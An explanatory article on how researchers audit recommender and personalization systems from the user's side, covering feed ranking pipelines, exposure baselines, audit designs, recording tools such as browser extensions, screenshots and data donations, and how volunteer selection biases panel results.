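# Auditing recommender and personalization systems from the user's side

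## What is an audit from the user's side, and why do researchers need one?

A recommender system is software that picks items for one person from a larger stock and puts them in order. Facebook's feed and YouTube's homepage both work this way. Because the choice depends on who is looking, two people can open the same app at the same minute and see different things. For example, Ines and Paul live in the same town and have the same friends, groups and followed pages on Facebook, including the local newspaper. Ines sees many posts about the coming council election, while Paul sees hardly any. Paul may have a habit of skipping politics, or the company may be testing a new ranking formula on some users, including him, but neither he nor Ines can tell the reason from their phones.

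The company could find out from its own records, which show which posts were eligible for Paul's feed, what score each one got, which ones appeared and which he clicked. Outsiders rarely get to see these records, which are called platform-held data (or, by some researchers, intermediary data, because the company stands between users and content). A user-side audit instead studies the system through what users see on their screens or can export from their accounts, without the company's cooperation. Researchers may observe a panel, which is a group of people recruited and followed over a period. They may also ask for data donations, in which participants knowingly hand over data about themselves, usually a file exported from the platform. User-side audits are one kind of algorithm audit, which *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes as repeatedly querying an algorithm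 and inferring from its outputs how it works and what effects it may have.

### From inventory to screen

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public explainer that Facebook's owner updated in June 2026, sets out how the feed handles posts from a user's own connections. Together with a longer page on ranking by Meta, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. The system gathers the inventory, the pool of items from which it could choose for this user at this moment. For Facebook that means recent posts from friends, groups and followed pages, minus those that moderation has flagged. In 2021 Facebook put the number at more than a thousand candidate posts per person.
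2. A lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts.
3. Further models predict what the user will do with each post, for instance whether she will comment on it or how long she will watch a video. Meta counts over 100 such models, which draw on thousands of signals.
4. The system combines the predictions into one relevance score per post and sorts by it, with some adjustment so that the user does not get several videos in a row.
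5. It mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow, then advertisements, and displays the list.

Only the end of step 5 is visible on the screen. A researcher looking over Ines's shoulder can note which posts appeared, in what order, and what she did with them. The inventory, predictions and scores stay on Meta's servers. Not seeing the inventory matters most when a post is absent, because the screen looks the same whether moderation removed the post, the lightweight model dropped it or a low score placed it too far down the feed for Ines to reach. A patient researcher could rebuild part of the inventory of posts from connections by visiting every page and group that Ines follows. This is hopeless for recommended posts, because they are drawn from a portion of all the public content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

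Other platforms follow the same outline. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, reduce it to moderation, candidate generation and ranking, and they warn against talking about "the" algorithm. YouTube had at least six recommendation features, including the homepage, search and autoplay, each with its own development team and objectives, so a finding about one does not carry over to another.

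### Exposure, engagement and baseline

Suppose Ines's inventory holds 1,000 posts, 100 of them about the election. She scrolls through 50 posts, 10 of them about the election. That counts as 10 exposures to election posts, whether or not she noticed them, because exposure means only that an item appeared on her screen. She opens two of the posts and comments on a third. Those actions are engagement, which covers anything a person does with an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching.

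Whether 10 out of 50 is a lot depends on the baseline, a comparison that stands for what she would have seen without the ranking under study. One possible baseline is the same inventory with the newest posts first. If 4 of the newest 50 posts concern the election, election posts make up 20 percent of her ranked feed and 8 percent of the baseline, so the amplification is 20/8, or 2.5. Another possible baseline is a random draw from the inventory, which would give 10 percent and an amplification of 2. Both figures are correct, but the researcher has to name the baseline for either to be meaningful. Paul has the same inventory and 2 election posts in his first 50, so his amplification on the newest-first baseline is 0.5, which means the ranking showed him half as many election posts as newest-first order would have.

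On Facebook, a researcher can approximate the newest-first baseline from the user's side with the "Following" view, which lists posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order, but not the random-draw baseline, which requires the full inventory. As Meßmer and Degeling point out, a chronological feed is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one. It favours whoever posts most often.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

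The word "audit" came to this field mainly from research on racial discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which proposed applying the method to internet platforms, traces it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In an in-person audit, testers of different races apply for the same home or job, and the researcher compares how landlords or employers treat them. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) goes back further, to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. Some of these groups ran "community self-surveys", in which researchers trained residents to gather evidence of discrimination themselves. Volunteers who record their own feeds today are more like those residents than like hired testers.

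In in-person tests, two testers always differ in more than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore moved to correspondence studies, in which the applicant exists only on paper. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés with varied names. Applicants whose names signalled that they were Black got markedly fewer callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names, they could attribute the gap to the name. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) reports that social scientists generally accept the method and courts have held it legal, although it depends on deceiving employers without their consent.

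Moving the method to platforms changed its target. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote, Google had up to 98 percent of the search market in some countries, so an audit of search is in practice an audit of one company, which has lawyers and a motive to resist. The input also became harder to control. A researcher who writes a résumé for an audit decides everything on it, but real users arrive with years of clicks and friendships that no researcher assigned.

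Sandvig and colleagues open with an older case in which people could detect bias by watching the screen. SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960, listed flights from many carriers, and the company's staff knew that users tended to pick the first one. Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The agents could catch the bias because they knew which other flights were available, whereas the reader of a personalized feed doesn't know what else it could have shown.

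### The designs and what each gives up

Sandvig and colleagues distinguish five audit designs: code, noninvasive user, scraping, sock puppet, and crowdsourced or collaborative. Penn HCI course slides from spring 2026 still include this list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a survey that the British research body wrote for regulators, lists six methods. It keeps code, scraping and sock-puppet audits, lists programming interfaces separately, and divides the work with real people into user surveys and crowd-sourced audits.

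In a code audit, the researcher reads the program. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a team that examined the code of a DNA forensic system and found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published algorithm audits, lists code auditing among the methods that deserve more attention. Code audits are less promising for feeds, because a feed's behaviour arises from code and personal data together. Sandvig and colleagues report that when Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called Twitter's 2023 release "highly redacted" and incomplete. In January 2026 the same platform, now X, released what the trade outlet PPC Land (2026) described as the complete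 source code of its "For You" feed, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks. Such releases help outsiders understand what the engineers were aiming at, but reconstructing one person's feed would also require that person's data and the posts available to show them at that hour.

A scraping audit uses a script to collect pages or search results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count 76,897 micro-genres in Netflix's catalogue. Scraping suits public material, but a change in a site's layout can break the script, and a script that isn't logged in gets no personal feed. An API audit instead queries the platform's own programming interface; a research API lets approved researchers query selected data. An API is less likely to break, but the platform decides what data it provides, and the results may differ from what users get. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of Dhiraj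 Murthy, who used YouTube's API to check whether the site recommended videos from the Islamic State group. He found that YouTube had apparently made efforts against them by 2020, but he could not tell whether someone with a viewing history would have received the same recommendations.

Sock puppets are accounts that researchers, or their software, run in imitation of a user. They supply the history that scraping lacks, and the researcher controls that history, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan controlled the names. Comparing two puppets that differ in only one habit is close to a proper experiment. The method is less realistic, though, because somebody has to guess what a "teenage" or "conservative" puppet would watch, and the resulting feed depends on that guess.

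The remaining designs use real people and are the core of user-side auditing. In a noninvasive user audit, participants report or share what they saw in their ordinary use. Sandvig and colleagues had reservations about this design. Without random assignment, worse search results for poorer users could have many causes. The sample must also include enough people of every relevant kind, and memory is unreliable. In other survey research, error rates had reached 50 percent when investigators checked self-reports against measured behaviour. Sandvig and colleagues added that screenshots or browser plug-ins would reduce the memory problem. They found the crowdsourced audit more promising, in which people carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from different countries. It works like a sock puppet audit except that the testers are human, so it is much less likely to break rules against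 bots.

Later projects blurred this distinction. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup, an American newsroom, paid over 2,000 people to install a custom browser that captured what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Vecchione and colleagues class the project as a noninvasive user audit because people used the sites as usual, while the Ada Lovelace Institute calls it crowd-sourced. In this broader and more practical usage, a crowdsourced audit is any audit whose observations come from many ordinary users, often self-selected volunteers.

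Automatic capture solves the memory problem but not the causal one. The Markup warned that its comparisons did not prove that Facebook was targeting content at particular groups, because friends and social networks also shape a feed. Relying on volunteers creates other problems. People who agree to take part may differ from those who do not in the thing under study (selection bias), some drop out before the study ends (attrition), and those who know they are being watched may scroll differently (reactivity). DataSkop, a German data donation project on YouTube recommendations before the 2021 federal election, recruited through public channels and, according to Meßmer and Degeling, had a skewed set of donors.

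### Why outsiders turned to users

Users sometimes find problems in a system without a researcher's help. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects such cases. In one, an entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. One couple can establish only that their own limits differ. To find out whether women in general get lower limits, someone has to recruit many couples and compare their records.

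Researchers used to be able to collect public posts more easily by querying the platforms' interfaces, some of which were free. Twitter ended free access in 2023 and set prices beyond most university budgets, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. Before Meta launched its newer Content Library in 2023, Search Engine Land reported that it would cover public posts, pages, groups and events. A catalogue of what people published does not show the order in which Ines's feed presented it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request internal data, but only from very large platforms and only for research on systemic risks. Its rules began to apply in full in 2024, ten years after Sandvig and colleagues made their proposal.

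Timing is another reason to work with users. Metaxa and colleagues note that these algorithms change constantly, often silently, and leave no record of what users have seen. An outside researcher who wants to know what was on Ines's screen last Tuesday will usually need a recording made that day.

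## How do researchers record what a person is shown?

The word "shown" covers several different events. Suppose the local newspaper publishes a post about the council election while Ines is scrolling through Facebook on her laptop. Facebook's server sends the post to her browser in a batch with others. The browser loads it into the page, at first below the part she can see. As she scrolls, the post enters the viewport, the visible part of the window. She may then look at it, and she may click it. Posts drop out at every step, so the size of her feed depends on where a researcher counts. With invented numbers for one sitting:

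| Step | Posts | What can count them |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the browser | 40 | Extensions that intercept the platform's data |
| Loaded into the page | 35 | Extensions that read the page |
| Inside the viewport | 25 | Extensions that track scrolling, screenshots, screen recordings, a few exported files |
| Looked at | 15 | Eye trackers in a laboratory; elsewhere, time on screen as a rough substitute |
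| Clicked | 2 | Extensions, commercial meters, most exported files |

Exposure starts when a post enters the viewport, so counting loaded posts overstates exposure, and counting clicks misses nearly all of it.

### One news app, three answers

The choice of which step to record can change an audit's conclusion. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of a mobile news app's own logs, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The study was done inside the company, so it was not a user-side audit, but it could compare what people said they wanted, what the app recommended and what they opened, which outsiders can rarely do.

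The app's profiles look accurate when compared with users' stated preferences, partly because many people like the same categories. For 77 percent of users, the news category they clicked most was among their declared interests. When Park randomly swapped declared interests among users, the figure was still 62 percent. A stricter measure takes a user's declared interests and top three clicked categories, and divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. It averaged only 0.23.

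Recommendations explain few of the clicks. Of the 11,440 clicks that Park could compare with a recommendation list from the same day, 11.29 percent were on articles in that list. The expected share would have been 9.13 percent if each user's list had been drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day. The personal lists were therefore somewhat related to what people read, but about two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections of the app.

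Measured diversity also depends on which step is recorded. The largest category made up 37 percent of recommended items and 69 percent of clicks, so an auditor who had only the clicks would judge the app much less varied than one who had only the recommendations. Part of this gap arises because five clicks cannot cover as many categories as a hundred recommendations. Park corrected for this by sampling from each user's recommendations only as many items as the user had clicked. The gap in entropy, which measures how evenly items spread across categories, was 0.29 before the correction and, among users with at least five clicks, 0.03 after it. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, clicks remained somewhat more concentrated than recommendations after the correction.

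Park uses "logged exposure" to mean a list that the app generated for a user on a given day. The company's logs do not show whether the list ever appeared on the user's screen, or whether it appeared before the click. A screen recording would be better evidence of both.

### Extensions that read the page

A browser extension is a small program that a participant adds to Chrome or Firefox and that can read the pages the browser loads. Tracking Exposed, a project on algorithmic personalization, built one for YouTube. After YouTube finished sending the suggested videos, the extension sent a copy of the page's HTML (the code the browser uses to draw the page) to a server in Germany. Software there extracted each suggestion's position, title and channel, and recorded whether YouTube had marked it as recommended for that viewer. The data listed each participant under a pseudonym made of three random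 foods, such as pizza-broccoli-tangelo.

The extension covered only the pages where people watch a video, so it missed the YouTube homepage. It also recorded the twentieth suggestion in the same way as the first, although a viewer who never scrolled down would not have seen the twentieth. The project also depended on the companies that control browsers and their extension stores, and it reported "a few" takedowns of its extensions.

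Redesigns are a more routine danger. An extension finds posts in the HTML using selectors, which are instructions such as "take the text in the second box of each article". When the platform rearranges its page, the selector no longer matches anything. Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) warn in *Social-Annotate* that tools then fail silently and leave gaps that are hard to detect afterwards. A researcher may see fewer posts from Ines that week and conclude that she used Facebook less.

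Their own extension, which can attach survey questions to posts on 12 platforms and store the posts a user sees, comes with a repair program built on a large language model:

1. The program takes a saved copy of the redesigned page, trims it and gives it to a model such as Claude or Gemini, with a description of the fields the extension needs.
2. The model proposes new selectors. The program tries them on the saved page and returns any error to the model for another attempt.
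3. The program loads the extension with the new selectors in a real browser, scrolls, submits a test survey and checks that the stored record contains the correct post identifier, time and engagement counts.
4. It lists the changes for a person, who must approve them before they go into use.

Najafi and colleagues tested this on archived pages of X from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026. The repaired extension worked on all five and missed only the posting times on the 2010 page. It also passed on two archived versions of Bluesky and on current pages of Reddit, Mastodon, WhatsApp, Telegram and Truth Social. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model. They did not test sites such as Instagram, where some elements, including comments, appear only after a click, so a saved page lacks them. These are good results for a task that used to require a developer for every redesign, but all come from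 saved pages, not from a redesign during a study. A repair also cannot recover the feeds that participants saw while the extension was broken.

### Extensions that intercept data or run their own searches

A browser extension can avoid relying on the page's layout by reading the data before the browser displays it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built a Chrome extension that intercepts the traffic between the web page and the servers of Facebook, X and Reddit. They used it to alter feeds, but the same method can also record them. The data usually arrive in labelled fields for the post's identifier, author and time, so a cosmetic redesign doesn't break the recording, although a change in the data format still can. This method can overcount what people see, because platforms send posts ahead of time to keep scrolling smooth, and a user may close the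 tab before reaching them. A careful study would combine the intercepted data with a record of which posts appeared on screen.

Other extensions make requests of their own. At noon every day, for example, an extension could open Google in each participant's browser, search for the same party names and save the results. Differences in the results then can't be due to the wording or time of the search. The method is similar to using a sock puppet, except that the account and its history belong to a real person. Tracking Exposed asked users for permission to run code on a schedule for such experiments, but had not yet used it. The results record what the platform would have shown participants, but they don't count as exposures, because participants didn't choose the search and may not have seen the results. The automated searches may also enter a participant's history and influence later results,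 and a platform may mistake them for a bot's.

### Commercial meters and the problem of time

Market research companies maintain panels whose members install a meter, software that logs the address and time of each page visit. A meter is useful for following people across the web, since it would record Ines's visit to the newspaper's site whether she came from Facebook, a search engine or a bookmark. But it would record almost nothing about her Facebook feed, because the address of Facebook's homepage is the same whatever posts are on it.

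Researchers have also used such logs to infer how long people stayed on a page and which page led them to the next. Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues tested both inferences in *Rally and WebScience* (2023). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the Rally platform to recruit volunteers for browser studies, and WebScience is a toolkit for writing the study extensions. The toolkit handles some problems that simpler extensions don't. For instance, YouTube can change the address and the video without a full page load, so an extension that waits for page loads would miss the second video.

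To measure attention, WebScience counts time only while a page is in the selected tab of the selected window, and pauses when the mouse and keyboard are idle. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give the example of a user who reads page A for 30 seconds, opens page B in a new tab and reads it for 17 seconds, then returns to A for 45 seconds and clicks a link to page C. The correct times are 75 seconds for A and 17 for B. A log of page loads would show 30 seconds for A and 62 for B, and would make it look as if B led to C.

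In one month of 2022, 1,817 participants made about 4.5 million page visits with the extension installed. The interval between page loads differed from WebScience's measure of attention by at least 25 percent on 36.7 percent of visits. Dwell time, from the opening of a page to its closing, differed by that much on 38.2 percent. Guessing the previous page from the order of loading gave the same address as WebScience 63.3 percent of the time. These errors are relative to WebScience's measure, which is also imperfect because a person can look away from a selected tab. Errors in time were larger for younger participants, apparently because they keep more tabs open, so a study that used page-load times to compare the attention of young and old readers would partly be measuring how many tabs they keep open.

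Running code on the participant's computer also lets researchers collect less data. One Rally study classified news articles inside the browser and reported only the classifier's yes-or-no result, without the article's address, title or text.

### The gap on phones

None of these extensions can record what people see in phone apps such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because an extension can read only what is in its browser. This is why Stray and colleagues accepted only people who reported doing at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop. If Paul uses social media only through phone apps, a browser study records nothing he sees. Researchers can record phone use in several ways, but each misses something.

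**Automatic screenshots** work across apps and record what is visible on the screen. The Screenomics framework, for example, captures the screen every five seconds. Sorting the images used to be slow, but *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used GPT-4o to sort 34,000 smartphone screenshots by activity. A harder problem is that screenshots miss what appears between them. If someone spends two seconds on each post, a screenshot every five seconds will miss more than half of the posts. In *ScreenTK* (2024), participants read a text and sometimes followed a link, and screenshots every five seconds missed 57 percent of these detours in one test and 38 percent in another. Continuous capture of the text on the screen missed only one detour.

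**Screen recording** closes those gaps but collects private material and a lot of video. *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes an Android app that discards footage from everything except Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The app uses image analysis to pick out the advertisements and puts them in an album, where participants can delete any they don't want to send. *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025) reports that researchers paid more than 100 people to use it during the 2025 Australian federal election. Because the app keeps no ordinary posts, its data cannot show how much of a feed was advertising.

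**The accessibility service** is the part of Android that passes the text and layout of a screen to software such as screen readers for blind people. *Crepe* (Lu, Cox and colleagues, 2024) uses it to collect specific items. The researcher taps an example, such as an advertiser's name in an Instagram Story, and the app then looks for the same kind of item on participants' phones. Lu and colleagues compared the app's output with a hand-labelled recording in a laboratory test with five participants. The app collected 95.8 percent of the 528 advertisements, Uber prices and news recommendations, and 96 percent of what it collected was correct.

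To reach that accuracy, the researchers had to demonstrate three layouts, because Instagram sometimes placed the word "Sponsored" in a text field and sometimes in a button. Screens with more than 500 elements could slow Crepe enough to lose data, and the accessibility service sometimes passed on text that was not visible. The service also gives little access to graphics that an app draws itself, and Crepe does not analyse images or video, which is a serious limit on TikTok. Crepe highlights each item it collects in yellow, which shows participants what is being recorded but may also change how they behave.

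**A substitute app** does on a phone what a browser extension does on a computer. Garimella (2025), in *Data Donation on Social Media*, built an Android app that opens Instagram's mobile website in a browser that the researcher controls. Ninety-nine people used it for 15 minutes each, and it collected 10,563 posts from their home feeds. Preliminary checks suggested that the content largely matched that of the official app, but the order might differ, so the method is less suitable for studying ranking.

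Crepe, the Australian toolkit and Garimella's Instagram app all require Android, but iPhone users can still take **manual screenshots**, which need no special software. ShiptCalculator, described by Lu and colleagues, collected screenshots of pay histories from delivery workers, extracted the figures automatically and texted the workers to check them. A pay history is a fixed page that everyone can find, but with a feed, participants have to choose which posts to screenshot and will probably skip the ordinary ones that researchers need for comparison.

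### Donating an exported file

The platform itself also keeps a record of phone use, and users can ask for a copy. Wedel, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, distinguishes three main forms of data donation by how much they ask of participants and how much detail they provide. One consists only of usage totals from the device. For studying feeds, the more useful form is the exported file, and a donation usually goes like this:

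1. **Request.** The participant asks for the file in the app's settings. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right and the platform one month to answer. The large platforms also offer exports in many other countries.
2. **Wait.** Google's export takes anything from a few minutes to several days, as Garimella notes, and the participant has to remember to come back. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), 203 of the 430 people who signed up to donate TikTok data never did. Garimella's YouTube tool removes the return visit: with the participant's permission, it checks their Google Drive, fetches the finished export and then gives up its access.
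3. **Local filtering.** A script on the participant's own device removes names, private messages and whatever else the study does not need.
4. **Consent.** The participant decides what to hand over. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), donors could choose among the fields of the file.
5. **Upload.** The researchers receive the filtered file. If the filtering runs on their server instead, the participant has to trust them with the raw one.

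NORC's *Data Donation*, a page by the Chicago research organisation, promises "a direct, accurate view of what people see and do online". Whether a file offers that depends on the platform. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared three exports as they stood at the end of 2024:

| Platform | Record of viewing | Engagement | Viewing history goes back |
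|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Videos watched, with no label for advertisements | Likes, searches, shares | About 6 months, for some users 15 |
| Instagram | Posts, videos and advertisements viewed, but not Reels | Likes, comments, searches | At most two weeks |
| YouTube | Videos watched and advertisements, with labels | Comments, searches; likes only in the wider Google export | The life of the account |

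To check the files, Karnam and colleagues had sock puppets watch 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly thirty sessions per platform, then compared the exports with their own logs. TikTok's file contained every video, and YouTube's contained 99.5 percent of them. Instagram's contained the home feed but none of the Reels, though it listed the accounts' likes on Reels.

Even a complete watch history means different things on different platforms. TikTok's feed plays videos automatically, so its history is close to a list of exposures. On YouTube's homepage, a viewer normally picks a video from a page of thumbnails. The export omits the videos she passed over, so for the homepage it records engagement. Garimella classes the YouTube histories he collected, 4.3 million videos from 285 Americans, as exposure data. That is accurate for the videos in the histories, but the data don't show which recommendations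 viewers ignored.

The exports also omit the time a user spent on the platform each day. The 2023 TikTok study had to infer how long donors watched each video. Inferring this from the gap between two timestamps has the same weakness as the page-load method, because it cannot distinguish a viewer who has put down the phone from one who is still watching.

Facebook's data export lacks identifiers for pages and groups, so Garimella used a tool to ask 1,336 Americans for access to the lists of public pages and groups they followed or belonged to, about 389,000 in all. Researchers can look up what those sources posted. Garimella calls these posts "potential exposure" and treats them as an upper bound on what the participants could have seen from those sources. They only partly reconstruct the inventory, and are more useful alongside a recording of the same person's screen.

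### Chatbot histories

Researchers now collect chatbot histories in the same way. A ChatGPT user requests an export in the settings, then downloads the archive when an email arrives. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), the archive contains the user's messages and the chatbot's answers, with the time and the model used, as well as lists of the conversations the user shared and the answers they rated. Because it includes the chatbot's output, the archive is in one respect better than a feed export, which often gives only a link to a post that may have since disappeared.

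The collections have grown quickly. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared the histories of 300 people with WildChat, a large public set of chatbot logs. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, against 1.7 in WildChat, and the histories covered each person for longer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), participants from the same four countries donated complete histories after a script on their own machines had removed personal details. As with TikTok, many people drop out or decline. Of 2,884 participants in the study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 finished and donated their ChatGPT history.

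In some studies, researchers never receive the conversations. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of chatbots' environmental impact, participants loaded their chat history into an online notebook, ran a script to count their queries, and reported only the totals. This was enough to measure how many queries people made, but researchers would need the text to audit the answers.

Most of this work examines the chatbot's advice, its memory or its users' habits. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to an audit of a recommender system. It gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The exported conversations include traces of the chatbots' web searches, so researchers can examine the search as well as the final answer. They can't tell from the exports whether the user read the whole answer.

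## Who takes part, and whom can they stand for?

All of these recording methods need people who agree to be recorded. The American newsroom ProPublica built a tool that collected the political ads its users saw on Facebook, and offered it to ProPublica readers. Julia Angwin, who worked there at the time, recalled that "there were basically no conservative ads" in the results. In a January 2021 newsletter from The Markup, which she edited by then, she blamed the recruitment, because Facebook was showing conservative ads to people who did not read ProPublica.

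### Volunteers, paid panels and random samples

Volunteers are the cheapest participants because auditors don't pay them and can recruit them through a news article or campaign. They tend to resemble the audience of whoever recruited them. ProPublica's volunteers were its readers, and according to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the Rally platform drew its participants from people who had chosen Firefox as their browser.

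Angwin used a paid opt-in panel, recruited through a survey company, for her next project, The Markup's Citizen Browser. Researchers can set quotas for age and education, for example, but quotas don't correct for other differences, such as how much time people spend online. Citizen Browser had more than 2,200 paid panelists, about 1,000 of them on any given day, and cost at least a quarter of a million dollars. An early analysis of Georgia drew on about 53 people. Angwin was not sure that even the full panel was representative enough, and compared it to a news article based on interviews with a thousand people in a diner instead of three.

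In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a list of addresses, so each person has a known chance of being invited. NORC, for example, recruits its AmeriSpeak panel from randomly selected American households. People who are invited can still refuse. For one AmeriSpeak survey, the recruitment rate was 24.9 percent and 31.0 percent of the sampled members completed the questionnaire, for a combined response rate of 7.7 percent.

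That survey only asked questions. Samples shrink again when researchers ask people to hand over data, because some refuse. GESIS, a German social science institute, runs a digital data panel in which about half the members come from a probability sample, according to its *Call for Research Proposals*. GESIS's *Digitale Verhaltensdaten im ALLBUS* reports that when the institute invited respondents from ALLBUS, a long-running national survey, 104 of them ended up in the web-tracking study. A sample that small gives imprecise estimates. But researchers who start from a survey know who declined and what they had answered before, whereas ProPublica could not know which Facebook users had never heard of its tool.

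### The National Internet Observatory

Most audits recruit people for one study and then disband the group. The National Internet Observatory, at Northeastern University in Boston, instead keeps a standing panel that outside researchers can apply to use. Its *FAQ* describes two kinds of participants: paid panelists recruited by survey companies, and volunteers who receive no reward. However, its *Join Today!* page now offers $10 to anyone who uses one of its apps for 30 days and $15 for more than one, so volunteers can be paid too.

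A new participant in the National Internet Observatory installs a browser extension or phone app, reads a description of the study, and must answer at least five of seven comprehension questions correctly. They then complete a survey on age, education and politics. According to the Observatory's *For Researchers* page, about 10,000 people have contributed browsing data since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active. Approved academics analyse the data on the university's own computers. By May 2026, they could apply for Google and Bing search data, time spent on web pages, and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026).

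A standing panel saves time. Its team repeated an earlier study of Google Search in a few weeks, where the original had taken years, according to Quintana Mathé, in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*. His slides, from around the 2024 US election, put the average cost at about $50 per participant and attrition at about 21 percent a month. At that rate, 24 of every 100 people would remain after six months, so the team has to keep recruiting. The slides also compare the active participants with national figures:

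| Group | Observatory | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 48% | 51% |
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7% | 22% |
| "Extremely liberal" | 13% | 5% |
| "Moderate" | 27% | 27% |
| "Conservative" | 11% | 22% |

The panel matches the country on gender and on the share of moderates, but differs widely from it on age and education. Quintana Mathé adds that many participants are professional survey takers. No census counts such people, so their effect on the results is harder to correct. The team planned to check the panel against commercial browsing data and to recruit a probability sample, perhaps with NORC.

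### Saying yes and taking part

Surveys of people's willingness to donate data overstate how many will do so. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80 percent said they would donate their data, but only about a third of those did, or roughly 27 percent of everyone asked. Response rates across data donation studies range from 1 to 38 percent, according to *Can We Get Rid of Bias?* (Hase and Haim, 2024). Part of the reason is that few people are familiar with the process. In a representative Swiss study that Hase and Haim cite, only 8 percent of participants had ever requested their data from a platform.

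*Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* surveyed 2,318 members of a German opt-in panel in August and September 2024 and invited them again in February 2025. The study offered €5 for a first data donation and €3 for each further one.

| Platform | First-wave donors | Share of the platform's users | First-wave donors who did not donate again |
|---|---|---|---|
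| Instagram | 130 | 8.2% | 74% |
| YouTube | 139 | 7.7% | 71% |
| Facebook | 104 | 6.8% | Unreliable |
| TikTok | 49 | 5.8% | 84% |
| Any of the four | 297 | 12.8% | 68% |

The last Facebook figure is unreliable because the company changed its export format during the second wave and the researchers' script could no longer read some files. Higher payments might have kept more donors. A University of Chicago study of TikTok, for instance, offers $13 for each of two donations.

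Donors could also delete entries before sending their files, and 13 percent of first-wave donors did. They mostly removed comments, searches and lists of accounts they followed. Nobody removed anything from a TikTok watch history, perhaps because it shows only links and times. This is fairly good news for an audit of exposure, since donors deleted less from their viewing records than from their searches.

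Who donates data matters more than how many people do. Hase and Haim reviewed earlier work and found that age, gender and education usually predict participation only weakly. Technical skill is a better predictor, and some studies find that left-leaning people and people interested in politics are more willing to donate. Keusch and colleagues found that people who trusted Facebook less were more likely to share their Facebook data, presumably to learn what data the company held about them.

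Hase and Haim also ran two experiments to try to improve participation, one with 345 students and one with 2,039 members of an online panel. They tested face-to-face technical help, personalised incentives and an appeal to the social value of the data. None of these effectively reduced dropout or the difference between donors and everyone else.

### How selection shifts an average

A simple formula gives the error that results from who joins:

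participant mean − population mean = Cov(p, Y) / mean p

Here Y is the quantity being measured, such as the number of election posts a person sees in a week, and p is that person's chance of joining. The covariance Cov(p, Y) is positive if people with a higher Y tend to be more likely to join, negative if they tend to be less likely, and zero if p has no linear relation to Y.

Suppose 10 percent of a platform's users are heavy users. They see 40 election posts a week and join the study at a rate of 4 percent. The rest see 5 posts and join at a rate of 1 percent. If the researchers invite 10,000 people at random, they get:

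| | Invited | Posts a week | Chance of joining | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 40 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 5 | 1% | 90 |

The true mean is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 posts. The panel's mean is (40 × 40 + 90 × 5) / 130, or about 15.8, almost twice as high. The formula gives the same gap of about 7.3 posts, which is the covariance (0.0945) divided by the mean chance of joining (0.013).

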